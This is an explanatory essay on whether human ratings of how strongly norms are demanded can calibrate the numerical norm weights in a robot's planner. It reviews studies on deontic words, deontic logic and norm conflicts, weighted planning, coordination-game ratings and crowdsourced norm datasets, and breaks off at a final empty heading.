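# Using human ratings of norm strength to set norm weights in robots

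## What is norm strength, and why would a robot need a number for it?

Norm strength is how strongly a community demands that its members perform an action or avoid it. People object to a passenger who talks on the phone in a train, but they object far more to one who pushes another passenger to the ground. Malle uses this pair in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, a set of four studies published in 2020, to illustrate that prohibitions come in degrees. Psychologists can ask people to rate those degrees, and roboticists have written planning software in which every norm has a number that sets how serious it is to break that norm. Whether people's ratings can supply those numbers is an open question, and it matters most when a robot cannot obey all its norms at once.

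A hospital care robot has to bring a patient her medication at noon, and it must not interrupt private conversations. At noon it finds her talking with her daughter, so it must either interrupt them or deliver the medication late. Its list of norms marks the delivery as "prescribed" and the interruption as "prohibited", but these labels don't settle the choice because neither ranks above the other. Most people would first want to know whether the medication can wait ten minutes, as a vitamin tablet could, and whether the conversation is about the weather or a diagnosis. They would be working out how strong each norm is in that situation.

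Olson (2025) notes in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that medical care robots already deliver medications and lab samples, but argues that artificial agents still lack social and moral competence. Olson gives the example of Google Assistant, which does not understand why it should not announce the weather to someone who is asleep.

### Norms, contexts and prevalence

"Norm" needs a narrower definition here than in everyday speech. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough members demand this of each other.

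A norm differs from a shared taste because people demand it of one another. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference. A norm also differs from a value such as fairness or dignity because it is an instruction for a particular setting, while a value covers many actions in many settings. The definition does not require sanctions, since a norm would still be a norm if the community had never had to punish anyone to keep it going. How harshly people react to a breach is therefore evidence of the norm's strength rather than the strength itself.

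Norms depend heavily on context, which includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the robot's own role. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a restaurant and a boardroom. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most frequently named norms of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene. Prohibitions were less tied to a single scene, but 37 of the 80 still appeared in only one. When a robot moves from a corridor into a patient's room, its duties largely change, and a norm strength measured in one place may not hold in the other.

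The two conditions in the definition don't always hold to the same degree. A norm's prevalence is the share of a community that follows it. Its strength, which some papers call normative demand or deontic force, is the degree to which people demand it of each other. The two usually rise together, since more people follow a norm when others demand it. But Malle and colleagues point out that when a community's norms are changing, demand sometimes stays strong while compliance declines. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody insists on much, because they benefit from following it.

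Suppose that staff on a busy ward have mostly stopped knocking before they enter, but patients still expect a knock and resent its absence. A robot that set the importance of knocking by counting knocks would set it far too low. Counting is also a problem for prohibitions, because when people comply with one there is usually no behaviour to observe. Malle and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors such as the severity of the consequences, but they concede that nobody knows the exact relationship. Prevalence is itself hard to measure. They give prevalence rates from 94% down to 21% for the eight leading norms in various everyday scenes, but these figures appear to count people who named the norm rather than people who obey it.

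### Three types of norm, and no degrees

The three classical types of norm are prescriptions (what one should do), prohibitions (what one must not do), and permissions (what one may do). For example, the care robot should deliver the noon medication, must not intrude on private conversations, and may use either of two corridors on its way. In the scheme that Malle and colleagues propose for planning, prescriptions generate goals, prohibitions stop the pursuit of a goal when it would involve a forbidden action or outcome, and permissions leave existing goals in place.

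Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, formalises these types. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* traces the field's beginnings as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. The standard system has one operator for each type. It can express that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, but not that one action is more strongly forbidden than another. English can express such differences, with words that range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required".

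The lack of degrees becomes a serious matter in a norm conflict, a situation in which every available action breaks at least one norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give the formal version. Two actions or states φ and ψ conflict when

O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

where O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". For the care robot, φ is that the medication arrives at noon and ψ is that nobody disturbs the conversation. Each is obligatory and they cannot both come about.

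Standard deontic logic assumes that conflicts like the robot's cannot occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* records this assumption as the "No Conflicts" axiom. Deleting the axiom is not enough. If delivering the medication and keeping quiet are each obligatory, a standard rule makes doing both obligatory. Doing both is impossible, and in classical logic an impossibility implies every statement. By another standard rule, whatever an obligation implies is also obligatory. The robot would then have a duty to deliver the medication, a duty not to deliver it, and a duty to do anything else, such as repaint the corridor. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this result normative explosion. Logicians know several ways to block it, but according to Kasenberg and Scheutz, all of them weaken some principle that had seemed self-evident. Blocking the explosion also does not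 settle which obligation the robot should follow.

A designer can remove some of these conflicts by stating the norms more exactly. Malle, Rosen and colleagues imagine a nurse-assistant robot that starts with the norm "be quiet in a patient's room" and later learns to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medication. Each addition applies to a narrower context, which removes the apparent contradiction. This method works for combinations that somebody has foreseen or that the robot has had a chance to learn. It also relies implicitly on norm strength, since whoever writes the medication exception has already judged that the announcement matters more than silence in that context.

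### Why an order of norms is not enough

Kasenberg and Scheutz start with the simplest rule for conflicts between norms, which is to rank the norms by strength and let the robot break the weaker one. They note that a ranking cannot resolve a conflict between norms that share a rank or cannot be compared, so for those cases they give each norm a weight, a positive real number. In the software they later built, a norm consists of a weight and a formula for what must hold over time.

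A second reason to use numbers is that a robot rarely knows that an action will break a norm; at best, it has a probability. Ranking norms by strength isn't enough to determine whether a one-in-eight chance of breaking a strong norm is worse than the certainty of breaking a weak one. If the norms have numerical weights, the planner, the part of the software that selects the robot's actions, can multiply each weight by the probability of breaking that norm and compare the results.

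Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated this with a simulated cleaning robot in a situation close to the hospital case. The robot had four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't injure humans or allow them to be injured (40,000). In one scenario, one room has broken glass on the floor, and a person in the other room is talking on the phone. The robot can ignore the glass, vacuum it up and damage itself, or interrupt the call to warn the person and leave the glass where it is.

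Ignoring the glass without a warning carries a penalty of at least 5,001, even for one time step. The dirty floor adds 1, and the 0.125 probability that the person walks in, multiplied by 40,000, adds 5,000. Vacuuming carries a penalty of 200. To give a warning, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8. The planner discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, so the interruption adds 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The glass also stays on the floor for good, which breaks the cleaning norm at every step and adds 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total for the warning is 103.96, the lowest of the three, so the robot interrupts the call.

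The size of the weights matters as well as their order. If the weight on not interrupting rises from 5 to 150, the four norms keep the same ranking, but the penalty for the warning rises to about 219. Vacuuming then has the lowest penalty of the three courses, so the robot would damage itself rather than interrupt a phone call. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires a person to specify the weights in advance, and here they chose the weights themselves. That is reasonable in a proof of concept, but it gives no reason to think that any community considers an injury 8,000 times as serious as an interruption.

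### From ratings to weights

A robot's designers could ask people how strong each norm is, but the resulting strength ratings are a different kind of number from the norm weights in the robot. A strength rating is the number or rank that a person gives to a specific norm, or to a deontic word such as "forbidden", to express their judgment of how strong it is. In one of Malle's studies, participants imagined being taught the norms of a community they were about to join. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how strongly that community wants its members to perform a behaviour that the teacher calls, for example, "essential".

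A norm weight is a parameter that a robot's planner multiplies by probabilities and adds up over time. People who rate norms have not agreed to this arithmetic. If someone gives 10 to "do not injure people" and 5 to "do not interrupt people", a planner that uses those ratings as weights will count two interruptions as being as bad as one injury, which would probably surprise the rater.

Calibration means setting the norm weights so that they correspond to human judgments of norm strength. The ratings probably can't be copied directly as weights, because the highest possible answer on an 11-point scale is 11 times the lowest, while the cleaning robot's weights run from 1 to 40,000. Either the ratings need some transformation before they enter the planner, or weights like those of Kasenberg and Scheutz are badly out of proportion, and the ratings alone do not show which. Malle, Rosen and colleagues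 proposed in 2020 that a robot should trade norms off by their graded strength, for instance by breaking a moderate prohibition to fulfil a strong prescription. They said their model still needed a full test.

Calibration needs four things from the ratings: a shared order, meaningful spacing, stability across contexts and raters, and agreement with how people judge violations.

Human ratings can calibrate a robot's norm weights only if people rank norms in the same order. If half the patients on a ward rank punctual medication above privacy and the other half do the reverse, the average reflects neither group's view. Malle's hypothesis of a common scale therefore requires people to rank the same words above the same others, with high inter-judge agreement, meaning that different raters' judgments of the same items closely match.

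The cleaning robot example, in which one weight changed but the ranking did not, shows why the spacing between weights matters. Malle asks whether the step from "suggested" to "encouraged" is as large as the step from "encouraged" to "called for", and leaves the answer open. If the ratings only put norms in order of strength, a planner that adds and multiplies them uses information the raters never gave.

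A rating collected from one group about one setting must also hold for the people and places the robot will encounter, or the designer must know how it changes. It is unclear, for example, whether an "unacceptable" act is always worse than an "objectionable" one. Malle also notes that nobody yet knows how consistently people use such words across contexts and over time.

The last requirement is that the ratings relate to what people do when someone breaks a norm. Malle expects norm strength to strongly predict moral judgments, which *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) describes as evaluations that a perceiver makes in response to the violation of a moral norm. Research on a related question offers some support. García Olier reports studies with 479 participants in total, in which how much people saw an agent as the cause of an outcome depended on how strong a norm the agent had broken. The ratings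 will never match blame perfectly, though, because blame also depends on causation, intention and reasons. A robot that interrupts a private conversation to deliver an urgent drug may break a strong norm and receive very little blame. To test the ratings fairly, an experimenter has to hold those other considerations constant and vary only the norm.

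## How do people order the words between "forbidden" and "required"?

English speakers largely agree on how to order deontic words by strength. The main evidence comes from four studies in which Malle asked people to rank such words, then to rate them, and finally to do both. Calibration requires at least a shared order, and single words make it easy to test for one because raters don't have to picture a particular ward or patient.

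Words also matter because people use them to teach norms. A host in Japan can tell a visitor that she should, must or absolutely has to take off her shoes, or that doing so is "recommended", "expected" or "mandatory". The visitor then learns both what to do and how much it matters. Malle hypothesized that these words mark points on a continuum of strength. Psychologists had already studied words for probability in a similar way, but they could compare people's reading of a word with a number that has an agreed mathematical meaning. Norm strength has no such outside standard, so Malle could only check whether people agreed with one another and whether the order of the words stayed the same when the task changed.

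### The four studies

For the ranking study, Malle searched dictionaries and thesauruses for adjectives that can describe an action. He found 20 for prescription and 19 for prohibition, then added words for permission to bring each list to 23. He recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of the two lists. They dragged the words into a column with the strongest at the top, and could put any word they didn't know in a separate box. The instructions gave examples only for the two ends of the scale. They described sitting in the back of a movie theatre as neither prescribed nor prohibited, feeding one's infant as very strongly prescribed, and killing someone out of hatred as very strongly prohibited.

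On average, people ranked the prohibitions in increasing strength from "frowned upon" through "improper", "unacceptable", "barred" and "prohibited" to "forbidden" and "illegal". They ranked the prescriptions from "appropriate" through "encouraged", "recommended", "expected" and "necessary" to "required" and "mandatory". Many neighbouring words were too close to tell apart, but the words formed four distinguishable clusters on each side, with "tolerated" on its own between permission and prohibition. A few words ranked unexpectedly. For example, "compulsory" was only just above "expected", despite its dictionary meaning, and its ranks were among the most scattered.

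Ranking forces people to put one word above another even if they think the two mean the same, so in the next study 393 people rated words from 1 to 10 and could give two words the same number. Malle also split the words on each side into two sets of 10 to 13, with five words in both, and gave the sets to different people. If a word's rating depended on the words around it, the five shared words should have received different ratings in the two sets, but they differed by only 0.09 points on average. For the words that had also appeared in the ranking study, average rank and average rating correlated at .98 on both sides, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations between averages can be this high even when individual raters differ a good deal.

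Earlier ratings had clustered near the top of the scale, so Malle extended it to 11 points for the third study. The 202 participants rated the words in the role of newcomers learning a community's norms. Their ratings formed five levels of prohibition and four of prescription.

Everyone in this study also rated seven permission words on a scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Discretionary" was close to neutral at −0.05, while "permitted" leaned towards encouraged at 0.41 and "tolerated" towards discouraged at −0.25. A visitor who hears that a hospital "tolerates" phone calls in the corridor will probably suspect that the staff would prefer her not to make one.

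The last study combined both tasks. Malle analysed the answers of 190 people, who each ranked eight words from one side and then rated the same words from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). He had added "suggested" to fill a gap that earlier studies had left at the weak end of the prescriptions. He kept the five words on each side that people separated most clearly in both tasks, and dropped others such as "essential" and "mandatory".

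| Type | Word | Mean rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | required | 10.30 | 10.09–10.51 |
| Prescription | expected | 8.87 | 8.56–9.18 |
| Prescription | called for | 7.31 | 6.89–7.73 |
| Prescription | encouraged | 6.31 | 5.88–6.74 |
| Prescription | suggested | 5.36 | 4.93–5.79 |
| Prohibition | frowned upon | 4.25 | 3.94–5.08 |
| Prohibition | objectionable | 5.89 | 5.48–6.30 |
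| Prohibition | unacceptable | 7.31 | 6.84–7.78 |
| Prohibition | barred | 9.47 | 9.08–9.86 |
| Prohibition | forbidden | 10.58 | 10.40–10.76 |

The row for "frowned upon" probably contains a misprint in either the mean or one end of the interval. Malle calculates each interval by going the same distance above and below the mean, and the other nine rows fit that formula. In this row, the middle of the interval (3.94 to 5.08) is 4.51, but the printed mean is 4.25. The error does not affect the order, since even the printed upper end of 5.08 is below the lower end for "objectionable".

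The order of the words varies less between studies than their values do. In the newcomer study, the interval for "forbidden" ran from 8.57 to 9.47. In the final study, on a scale of the same length, "barred" reached 9.47 and "forbidden" rose to 10.58. Participants in the final study had fewer words to rate and had just ranked them, which may have encouraged them to use more of the scale. A designer who wanted to give a robot the value for "forbidden" would have to choose which study to take it from.

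### What separates one level from the next

Under Malle's rule for choosing words, two words count as different levels when the 95% confidence intervals for their average ratings do not overlap. A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates an average. If a researcher repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average for the population. Requiring no overlap is a stricter test of whether two averages differ than many researchers use.

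The difference between the average ratings of "suggested" and "encouraged" does not show that any one person distinguishes the words. The interval for each word extends 0.43 points either side of its mean. With roughly 95 raters on the prescription side, that width implies that individual ratings typically differed from the word's average by about two points, while the two averages are less than one point apart. If a person's ratings of the two words were unrelated, only about 62% of people would rate "encouraged" higher. The true share is probably larger, because someone who gives high numbers to one word tends to give them to others. Under the same assumption, 98% of people would rate "required" higher than "suggested".

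If one nurse calls a task "encouraged" and another calls a different task "suggested", a care robot therefore has only weak evidence that the first task matters more. The evidence would be fairly strong if the words were "required" and "suggested".

The rule also makes the number of levels depend on the number of raters. Four times as many participants would make the confidence intervals about half as wide. Words whose intervals now overlap might then separate, and the scale could have seven or eight levels on each side without any change in how people use English. Malle's choice of words also affected the number, since he added "suggested" while aiming for five levels on each side. The five levels are useful for building a questionnaire, but they are poor evidence that people think of prohibition as having five grades.

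### Graded norms or graded vocabulary?

Malle uses the order of the words to argue that people represent norms themselves as stronger or weaker. He starts from the finding that participants largely agreed on the order. If the words were only different ways of saying "prescribed" or "prohibited", participants could still have sorted them as instructed, but their orders would have no reason to match. He concludes that people must share a graded understanding of the words.

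The similarity between participants' orders is a good answer to the worry that the task gave them the idea that prohibition comes in degrees. Participants in the ranking study read that "most actions lie somewhere in the middle", which more or less tells them this. That could explain why they ordered the words, but not why so many of them chose a similar order.

The step from words to norms is less secure. Participants in the four studies judged what a speaker conveys by calling some unnamed behaviour "objectionable" or "barred", not actual norms. One could therefore object that the studies measured only vocabulary. A person could know that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" and still remember "do not interrupt private conversations" as a plain prohibition, with no degree of strength. She might pick the stronger word only when she speaks, because the listener is careless or the consequences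 would be bad.

Malle replies that the levels do not depend on particular words. "Unacceptable" and "disallowed" received statistically indistinguishable ratings, so either could mark the same level, and several combinations of words produced four or five levels. He takes this as some assurance that the levels are psychologically real.

The reply shows that the order does not depend on the quirks of one word. But we would also expect near-synonyms to mark the same strength, so the objector can accept this finding without giving up the objection. The paired words are also less interchangeable than the reply requires. "Called for" and "expected" were indistinguishable in the study with parallel sets, but they are separate levels in the final scale, at 7.31 and 8.87. Substituting one for the other worked in that study but would have merged two levels of the final scale. People may notice a difference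 between them only when they have to rank one above the other.

Participants may instead have sorted the words partly by how official they sound. Many of the strongest prohibition words, such as "barred", "banned" and "outlawed", suggest an authority with the power to make rules, while "frowned upon" suggests only that other people disapprove. But how official a prohibition is can differ from how serious the act is. A hospital may bar visitors from bringing flowers into intensive care but have no rule against laughing at a patient's diagnosis, which most people would consider far worse. A robot that took its norm weights from the words in the hospital's rulebook would give more weight to keeping flowers out than to avoiding cruelty.

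Malle has a second, indirect argument for graded norms. Researchers in moral psychology routinely ask people how bad, wrong or blameworthy a violation is, and people give finely graded answers, which would be hard to explain if norms came only in categories. But he acknowledges that those answers also depend on the severity of the outcome and the violator's state of mind and even character. Someone who thinks stealing a car is worse than stealing a pen may be applying a single norm against theft to two different losses.

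Degrees of wrongness can also mean two things. One wrong act can be more serious than another, although both are entirely wrong, or a single act can seem partly right and partly wrong, as when the care robot interrupts a private conversation to deliver an urgent drug. Only the comparison of seriousness bears on norm strength. Two conflicting norms are enough to make an act seem partly right and partly wrong, and both could be ungraded rules. Evidence that speakers call acts "somewhat right and somewhat wrong" would therefore not establish that norms have degrees.

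### Can categories produce the same order?

Words can be ordered without a continuum. In *"Must" people reason logically with "permission" in daily situations?*, Wong, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an account in which each deontic word either applies or doesn't apply in each of 13 situations. Each situation compares two options, doing something and the alternative, which is usually not doing it. Each option can bring praise, neutrality or blame. If the options bring different responses, praise is better than neutrality and neutrality is better than blame, which gives six situations. If both bring praise, either option may still be preferable or they may be equal, which gives three more, and the same holds if both bring blame. If both are neutral, they can only be equal, which gives the last situation.

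Each word's meaning is then a bitstring of 13 digits, with a 1 for each situation in which the word applies and a 0 for the others.

| Word | Bitstring |
|---|---|
| Obligatory | 0000000000111 |
| Preferable | 0000000011111 |
| Permissible | 0001111111111 |

Every 1 in the row for "obligatory" has a 1 below it in the row for "preferable", and every 1 in that row has a 1 below it in the row for "permissible". So anything obligatory is also preferable, and anything preferable is also permissible. The three words can be ordered by strength because each applies in fewer situations than the next, just as "square" is a stronger description than "rectangle". This order doesn't require degrees of obligation, so people could agree on it even if they thought of norms entirely in categories. Their agreement alone therefore cannot establish Malle's continuum.

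Wong and colleagues tested their scheme in three experiments, each with 50 native English speakers. Participants saw a picture of eight students, with anywhere from none to all eight wearing a red tie, and a sentence such as "Students are permitted to wear a red tie". They rated how well the sentence described the picture on a seven-point scale.

Agreement with "obligatory" and "permitted" rose with the number of ties in the picture, and was generally higher for "permitted". As the scheme predicts, agreement that there was "a preference" for ties was between the levels for "an obligation" and "a permission". The scheme also predicts that "non-optional" should suit both a picture with eight ties, where ties might be compulsory, and one with none, where they might be banned. Participants instead treated it much like "obligatory".

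These results don't distinguish between categories and degrees, because a graded account would also put preference between permission and obligation. The pictures are also limited because they show only prevalence, meaning how many students wear a tie, and not how strongly anyone demands it, so eight red ties could reflect a strict uniform rule or a fashion.

The scheme also doesn't easily account for finer distinctions. It separates what is obligatory from what is merely preferable, but "unacceptable", "barred" and "forbidden" would plausibly all have the string for impermissible actions, even though people rated them 7.31, 9.47 and 10.58. Wong and colleagues do allow words with the same bitstring to differ in their source. They give "must" and "ought" the same string, but argue that "must" normally comes from rules and laws while "ought" comes from moral judgement. This difference might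 explain why "barred" outranks "unacceptable", but it does not obviously explain why "forbidden" outranks "barred".

Degrees of blame also matter when norms conflict. When both options bring blame, Wong and colleagues count the less blameworthy one as obligatory. The care robot faces such a conflict when it must either interrupt a conversation or deliver the medication late. To classify either option as obligatory, it would first have to know which deserves less blame, and it cannot determine that from the categories.

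### Evidence from German

Malle tested his hypothesis only for English speakers. The closest comparison in another language comes from surveys in German-speaking medicine, where people who write clinical guidelines need to know how binding their wording sounds. These surveys were not meant to replicate Malle's studies, and they mostly concern verbs such as "must" and "should" in recommendations to professionals, rather than adjectives for a community's norms.

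The top of the order looks similar. Nast, Sporbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Study of Perceptions of the Extent to Which Guideline Recommendations Are Binding*, surveyed doctors on commonly used terms. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, cite that survey and two similar ones as evidence that "must" conveys the strongest obligation.

Words below the strongest level are harder to tell apart. In a pilot study described in *The importance of wording in guidelines recommendations* (2012), physicians varied widely in how binding they considered "soll" (shall) and "sollte" (should), although guideline authors used both frequently. Interpretations of negative statements varied more, and readers tended to skip the word "nicht" (not). Malle's prohibition words, such as "forbidden" and "barred", avoid this skipping problem because they don't need a separate "not".

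Speakers and listeners can also differ in how binding they consider a word. Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues, in *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, asked 136 guideline developers to rate 13 terms from 0 to 100, and compared their answers with those of guideline users in an earlier survey. The developers rated "soll" 8.7 points higher than the users did, but "darf nicht" (must not) 5.8 points lower. In two of five pairs, they also considered the negative wording more binding than its positive counterpart. The differences between the two groups are modest, but they could matter when someone uses words to teach a robot norms, since other people may understand those words as slightly stronger or weaker than the speaker intended.

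Griebenow and colleagues found much larger differences when they asked what people would do with a recommendation. They presented 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students with recommendations labelled only as strong or weak, and positive or negative. Given a strong positive recommendation, 87.3% would treat all eligible patients. Given a weak positive one, 8.6% would treat all of them, 47.2% would treat selected patients, and 44.1% would only consider treatment. About a quarter of participants felt unable to say how many patients they would treat on a weak positive recommendation.

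The ratings in Malle's final scale have a similar pattern. The intervals for "required" and "forbidden" are at most about half as wide as those for "called for" and "unacceptable". This is partly an effect of the scale, since ratings close to 11 have little room to vary. But the German doctors, who chose between courses of treatment instead of numbers, also agreed much more about strong recommendations than about weak ones.

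## How is the strength of a specific norm rated?

Malle's participants rated words such as "forbidden" without knowing what behaviour the speaker had in mind, but a robot needs a number for a specific norm, such as "do not talk loudly in a library". Researchers have asked people about many such norms, but few asked how strongly people demand the behaviour. Most asked how appropriate an action is, and some asked how good or bad it is.

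In 2020, Malle and colleagues suggested measuring a norm's strength directly by showing people a scene and asking them which actions are "required" there and which are only "suggested". They had already tried a simpler version with 100 people, who saw a picture of a scene and pressed a key to say whether a given action was, for example, "forbidden" in it. More than 90% recognised the prescriptions that belonged to a scene, and people rejected prescriptions borrowed from other scenes about half the time.

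Yes-or-no answers show what percentage of people agree with a norm, but not how strong the norm is. Nearly everyone would agree that one must not talk loudly in a library and that one must not set fire to it, so both norms would score close to 100% despite differing in strength. Malle and colleagues treat this percentage as an index of prevalence. They mention that strength could be a separate number, from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription.

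### Demanded, appropriate or admired

A nurse's colleagues demand very strongly that she wash her hands before touching a patient, but they don't thank her for it. If she stays an hour after her shift to sit with a frightened patient, they will admire her, though nobody demands it. People asked about strength would therefore rate hand-washing much higher, while people asked about approval would rate the extra hour higher. People asked about appropriateness might give both top ratings, since both suit a hospital. The answers differ less for prohibitions, because people usually disapprove of what they demand that others not do.

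Studies often ignore these differences. In *Language matters*, Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) list published work that asks people, or tells them, what is "appropriate", "approved", "desirable" or "okay", or what one "should" do. They note that researchers have used such expressions interchangeably. In their own donation experiment, the choice of expression affected how many people gave away everything they had.

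### Rating behaviours in situations

Psychologists collected appropriateness ratings long before anyone wanted them for robots. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) asked 52 undergraduates to rate the appropriateness of 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations.

Price and Bouffard found that behaviours and situations each explained a substantial part of the differences in ratings, and so did particular combinations of the two. Scoring the 15 behaviours and the 15 situations separately and adding the scores would therefore lose a good deal of information. For example, loud talk is less appropriate than reading in most places, and a library allows less than a park does, but a designer still has to ask about loud talk in a library specifically.

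As a result, the number of questions grows quickly. A companion study, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, used appropriateness ratings to sort the situations into four clusters and the behaviours into four. Some clusters of behaviours were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations. A designer could perhaps reduce the number of questions by collecting ratings for one situation from each cluster, although two situations in the same cluster may differ on the norm the designer cares about.

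### Paying raters to match one another

A person who rates how appropriate an action is may report her own opinion, but a norm depends on what a community demands. To address this, Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, paid raters to give the same answer as other raters. They applied the method to the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say.

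The 199 raters read a description of the game, without playing it, and judged every possible division as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". At the end of the session, the experimenter picked one action at random. Raters who had given the most common answer for that action received $5 or $10 on top of a $7 fee. A rater who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money would therefore still earn more by giving the answer she expected from the others. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral answer, since raters might have converged on it just because it was in the middle.

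They coded the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them to get a number N for each action. They chose the even spacing because it was intuitive and simple.

Each rater saw one of two versions of the game. In the standard version the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version both people start with $5, and the decider can give money or take it. The final divisions are identical, but the ratings differ:

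| Final division (decider, other) | N, standard version | N, bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters considered taking money worse than holding back the same amount. The last row shows that an average can hide disagreement. In the standard version, 43% of raters called giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate. Most raters had chosen one extreme or the other, but the average was 0.18, which looks like mild approval. A value of N near zero can therefore mean that people don't care much about an action or that they disagree about it.

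### How well the ratings predict choices

Krupka and Weber then tested whether the ratings could explain what other people did with real money. They assumed that the value, or utility, of an action *a* to the decider is

u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the decider keeps, in dollars, and N(a) is the action's average rating. The weights β and γ express how much people care about money and about appropriateness. In the statistical model they used, a conditional logit, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. People therefore choose better options more often, but not always.

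They estimated β at 0.656 and γ at 1.858 from the choices of 106 deciders. Moving from the least to the most appropriate rating raises N by 2, which adds 2 × 1.858 = 3.716 to the utility, while each dollar adds 0.656. The average decider would therefore give up 3.716 / 0.656, or about $5.66, to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

Krupka and Weber had used the ratings to predict more equal splits in the bully version, since every selfish alternative was rated lower there. Among people who gave away no more than half, the share who split equally rose from 17% in the standard version to 37% in the bully version. They also predicted that people who kept more than half would be more likely to keep everything in the bully version, because the gap in ratings between keeping all $10 and keeping $6 to $9 was smaller there. The share of this group who kept everything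 rose from 40% to 52%.

The model is less accurate about the size of these changes. With the published ratings and weights, it predicts that 19% of all deciders will split equally in the standard version and 27% in the bully version. In fact, 15% and 33% did, so the model accounts for less than half of the increase, even though Krupka and Weber estimated its weights from these same choices.

Krupka and Weber also applied the method to data from earlier experiments. In one, deciders could leave with the $10 before the other person learned that there was a game. Raters gave this exit −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping all the money in the standard game, which helps explain why most deciders chose to leave. The estimated price of appropriateness was $5.68, almost the same as before. In another experiment, with only $5 to divide, it was $2.67. When they used the weights from their own experiment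 to predict the other two, they got the general pattern right but predicted too much fairness in the $5 games. The amount of money people will give up to follow a norm seems to depend on the stakes.

Krupka and Weber argue that the raters were not just guessing what deciders would do, because nearly all raters called the equal split very appropriate, while most deciders kept more than half. Later tests have also mostly favoured the method. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders*, collected ratings separately from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the rater's role made no difference. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, extended the method from sharing money to tipping and punctuality, and asked people to match the ratings of others from either their own university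 or their country of birth.

This is good evidence that N measures a shared judgment that influences behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the strength of a specific norm, because N is assigned to an action rather than a norm. The −0.80 for keeping everything might reflect one strong norm of fairness or several weaker norms against greed and unkindness. The weight γ doesn't distinguish these possibilities either, because it applies equally to every action in the game.

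### Everyday rules of thumb

Paying raters to agree is practical for a dozen actions but expensive for thousands. To collect norms at a larger scale, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gave online workers one-sentence situations from web forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. The workers wrote general rules that the situations brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The 137 workers produced 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

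Workers then picked out the action in each rule and answered questions about it. One question asked how good or bad the action was according to the rule, on a five-point scale from "very bad" through "expected/OK" to "very good". Another asked how much cultural pressure workers or people they knew felt about the action, also on a five-point scale, from "strong pressure against" through "discretionary" to "strong pressure for". Another question asked what portion of people would probably agree with the judgment.

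For the question about good and bad, Forbes and colleagues told workers to record the judgment already in the rule, not their own view, and to mark any doubts under agreement. If the rule's writer had called talking in a library "horrible", a worker who considered it trivial would still have to choose something like "very bad".

The question about cultural pressure comes closer to measuring norm strength than the question about goodness. The workers' instructions give wearing clothes as an example of both "expected/OK", the middle answer on the goodness scale, and "strong pressure for", the top answer on the pressure scale. Buying groceries for a neighbour who is short of money is "very good", perhaps even heroic, but few communities demand it. A goodness scale can therefore put prescriptions in the wrong order of strength. A robot that took its norm weights from that scale would rank buying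 groceries above wearing clothes.

Forbes and colleagues found some morally charged actions that people felt no pressure about, and some morally neutral actions that they felt strong pressure about. They plotted the answers as numbers, multiplying judgments (from −2 to 2) by agreement (from 0 to 4). In a footnote, they warned that treating ordered categories this way is an abuse of notation and that the graphs were only illustrations.

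The size of the collection is also a misleading guide to how reliable the rating of a particular norm is. Fifty workers rated each of 400 rules, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) specifies that 100 of these came from each of the four sources. Those rules account for 20,000 of the full dataset's 365,000 sets of answers. The other rules have about 1.2 sets each, so for most rules the "community's" judgment is that of a single worker.

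Forbes and colleagues also trained language models on the data. In one test, a model received a situation and a set of ratings and had to write an action that fitted them. Human judges then rated the action, and the researchers scored the match between the two sets of ratings from 0 to 1. The best model for these two questions, a version of GPT-2, scored 0.51 for good and bad and 0.42 for cultural pressure. Rules picked at random scored 0.27 and 0.21. The models' scores don't show how accurately a model can predict a rating.

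### Robot actions in simulated rooms

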